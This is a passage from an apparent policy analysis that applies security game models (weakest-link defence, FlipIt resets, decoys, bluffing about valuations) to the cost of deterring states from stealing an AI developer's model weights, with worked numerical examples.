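Bier notes that an attacker who doesn't know what the defender values could infer it from what the defender protects. Suppose one in ten of a lab's unreleased models is a breakthrough worth $10 billion to a state and the rest are worth nothing to it. An attempt to steal a model succeeds 5% of the time if the model is on ordinary servers and 0.5% of the time if it is in an isolated facility.

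If the lab keeps every model on ordinary servers, the state expects $1 billion from stealing one at random, and a first attempt is worth $50 million. If the lab isolates only its breakthroughs, the state knows that any model in the isolated facility is worth $10 billion. A first attempt is again worth $50 million, because the tenfold rise in value cancels out the tenfold improvement in security. The lab gains only to the extent that the state can't afford the much larger number of attempts it would now need.

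Isolating everything would cut the value of a first attempt to $5 million, less than the attempt would cost, but would slow all the lab's work. The lab could get the same reduction by isolating about four ordinary models for every breakthrough, since the average model in the facility would then be worth only $2 billion to the state. The lab would also have to keep its staff and marketing from revealing which models mattered.

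Decoys work in a similar way. Bier mentions honeypots, which are computer systems that look valuable but contain nothing useful. If a lab stored three convincing fakes beside the real weights and a thief could take only one file per attempt, three out of four successful break-ins would yield nothing. In the running example, this would cut the cost of deterrence from $226 million to about $38 million. The decoys would only delay a state that could copy all four files at once or test them before leaving.

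### Bluffing about gains and losses

The loss-to-gain ratio R determines whether deterrence is worthwhile, so either side could spread false estimates of loss and gain to push the other into a damaging decision, as Ebel and Mitra point out. They leave this possibility to future work, but their formulas show what such a bluff could achieve.

Suppose a state that values the weights at $1 billion persuades a lab that it values them at $10 billion. Deterrence appears to cost about $2.5 billion, so the lab spends nothing, and the state succeeds 91% of the time. If the lab had known the real valuation, it would have spent $226 million and deterred the state.

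Exaggeration would fail against a government with $10 billion at stake, because the government would pay the $2.5 billion. A state that valued the weights at $10 billion would do better to understate its interest. If the government believed the state valued them at $1 billion, it would stop spending at $226 million, and the state would have a 90% chance of success.

Which lie helps the attacker therefore depends on the defender's budget. An intelligence report about how interested a foreign government is in a model is weak evidence if that government could have planted it. A developer also has reasons to mislead. To reduce the state's expected gain from stealing an unreleased model, it could understate what the model can do, although investors and customers usually want to hear the opposite.

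### Waiting for attacks and fixing what they expose

Protecting every possible route in advance wastes money on routes that no attacker would have used. Böhme and Moore (2010), in *The Iterated Weakest Link*, ask when it is better to wait for attacks to reveal the weak points. In their model, the defender faces several routes of attack, each with its own countermeasure, and knows only roughly what each route would cost an attacker. In every round, the attacker uses the cheapest open route if doing so is profitable, and the defender can close it before the next round.

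They give the example of British payment cards. After banks introduced chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, but criminals quickly shifted to foreign cash machines and online payments, where losses rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then began issuing card readers for online purchases.

In their numerical case, the asset is worth $1 million and each attack costs the defender $25,000. There are 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, and each one after that $1,000 more. The table compares a defender that can invest only once with one that can add defences later. An uncertainty of zero means that the defender knows exactly what each attack costs the attacker.

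| Uncertainty about attack costs | One chance to invest: defences | One chance to invest: rounds with an attack | Can add defences later: defences at the start | Can add defences later: rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At an uncertainty of 1, waiting allows more attacks but raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches are a side effect of a sensible defence. At higher uncertainty, a defender with only one chance gives up completely, because it can't tell which routes to close.

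Waiting is worthwhile because each attack costs only 2.5% of the asset's value, and the defender still has the rest to protect. Suppose an AI developer has ten routes to its weights, one of which is weak, and doesn't know which. It can close all ten at $20 million each, for a total of $200 million, or wait for an attack and close only the route it exposes. If the attack costs the developer $25 million, waiting costs $45 million. If the state steals the weights and the developer loses $1 billion, closing the route afterwards doesn't bring them back. In this example, waiting is cheaper only when a successful attack costs less than $180 million.

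For any one AI model, a developer is therefore like the defender with a single chance to invest. Böhme and Moore's figures suggest that such a defender gains a great deal by reducing its uncertainty first. In their model, a defender that would give up at an uncertainty of 4 builds 12 defences at an uncertainty of 1 and is attacked in only 2.4% of rounds. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds an earlier stage to the model, in which the defender pays for security engineering that reduces its uncertainty about weaknesses and raises the attacker's costs.

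### Learning from tests and failed attempts

A hired team of attackers can find the weak routes without taking the weights. Failed attempts by real attackers can also reveal weak routes, if the developer notices them. In the earlier example, where each attempt had a 5% chance of succeeding and a 10% chance of exposing the state, closing every route after one exposure limited the state's chance of success to one in three.

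If the developer instead closes only the route that the failed attempt exposed, the state moves on to the next one. With a one in three chance on each route, the state has about an 87% chance of eventually succeeding if there are five routes, and about 98% if there are ten. If the developer found and closed eight of the ten routes beforehand through testing, the state's chance would fall to about 56%. Raising the chance of exposure from 10% to 50% would achieve about as much, leaving the state a 61% chance with all ten routes open.

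Learning from attacks thus helps a small site with few routes much more than a sprawling one. Hired attackers who test a site may lack the tools or patience of a national intelligence service, and they may overlook the routes it would choose. Böhme and Moore also find that when countermeasures need large investments that the defender can't recover, a moderately uncertain defender should build more of them at the outset, even if it can add others later. That favours early spending on buildings and special chips.

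### Attackers who take control without being seen

Böhme and Moore's defender always sees the attacks against it. FlipIt, a game that the cryptographers Marten van Dijk, Ari Juels, Alina Oprea and Ronald Rivest introduced in 2012, covers attacks that the defender may not see. Two players compete for control of a resource such as a server. Either can pay a fee to seize it at any time, and neither finds out who holds it until making a move. Each player earns money for the time it spends in control.

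Suppose control of a server is worth $100,000 a day to an intruder and each takeover costs $1 million. If the defender resets the server every 20 days, a takeover at a random moment lasts ten days on average and earns $1 million, so the intruder breaks even. If the defender resets it more often, the intruder loses money on average. The defender can do this without evidence of an intrusion, which makes it useful against attackers who can stay hidden for years.

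The attacker's payoff in FlipIt grows with time in control, whereas a thief who has copied the weights no longer needs the server. Resetting the server helps only if copying takes longer than the thief can stay. With the limit on outgoing data described earlier, copying two terabytes takes about six months. If the developer removes any intruder every 20 days, a thief who stays ten days at a time has to break in about 18 times to finish. At $10 million for each successful break-in, the operation costs about $180 million, and each return gives the developer another chance to detect the thief. Without the data limit, one break-in is enough and resets achieve little. A developer can combine the two measures cheaply, because it has to replace passwords and rebuild servers from time to time anyway.

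### Several states at once

Copying the weights doesn't use them up, so one state's theft doesn't stop another. In the basic attacker model, a state fails completely with probability c/(Gλ), where λ is −ln(1 − s), or with certainty if that figure is 1 or more. If the states succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of them steals the weights is one minus the product of these failure probabilities:

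1 − [c₁/(G₁λ)] · [c₂/(G₂λ)] · [c₃/(G₃λ)] · …

with each bracket capped at 1.

Suppose three states value the weights at $1 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion, and each pays $10 million per attempt. The developer has the same defences as in the running example.

| Developer's spending | $1 billion state | $3 billion state | $10 billion state | At least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 97% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
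| $226 million | 0 | 67% | 90% | 97% |
| $726 million | 0 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| $2.5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spending $726 million deters two of the three states but leaves a 70% chance of theft by the one that values the weights most. Deterring all of them costs as much as deterring the state with the highest ratio of G to c, which need not be the state with the highest valuation. If the $3 billion state already had access to a supplier and could make attempts for $2 million each, its ratio would be 1,500, compared with 1,000 for the $10 billion state, and it would be the most expensive to deter.

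Attacks by several states on the same lab, like one state's repeated attempts, are unlikely to be fully independent. This brings the combined chance of theft closer to the most motivated state's chance alone. At $226 million, the combined chance could be from 90% to 97%. Weaker states can help the developer a little, because their failed attempts may expose routes that a stronger state planned to use.

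Deterring weaker states is still worthwhile if the harm depends on who has the weights. A government might worry more about theft by a small hostile state planning to use the model in attacks than about theft by a rival that is only months behind. But the stronger state might sell or share what it steals. A weaker state that expects to buy a copy has less reason to steal one, so its apparent lack of interest may not mean that the developer has deterred it.

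Uncertainty about valuations is also more dangerous when there are several attackers. In the opening example, a developer that spent $226 million faced a 20% chance of theft, because there was a 20% chance that the state valued the weights at $100 billion. If five states each independently had a 20% chance of valuing the weights that highly, the probability that at least one would steal them would be 67%.
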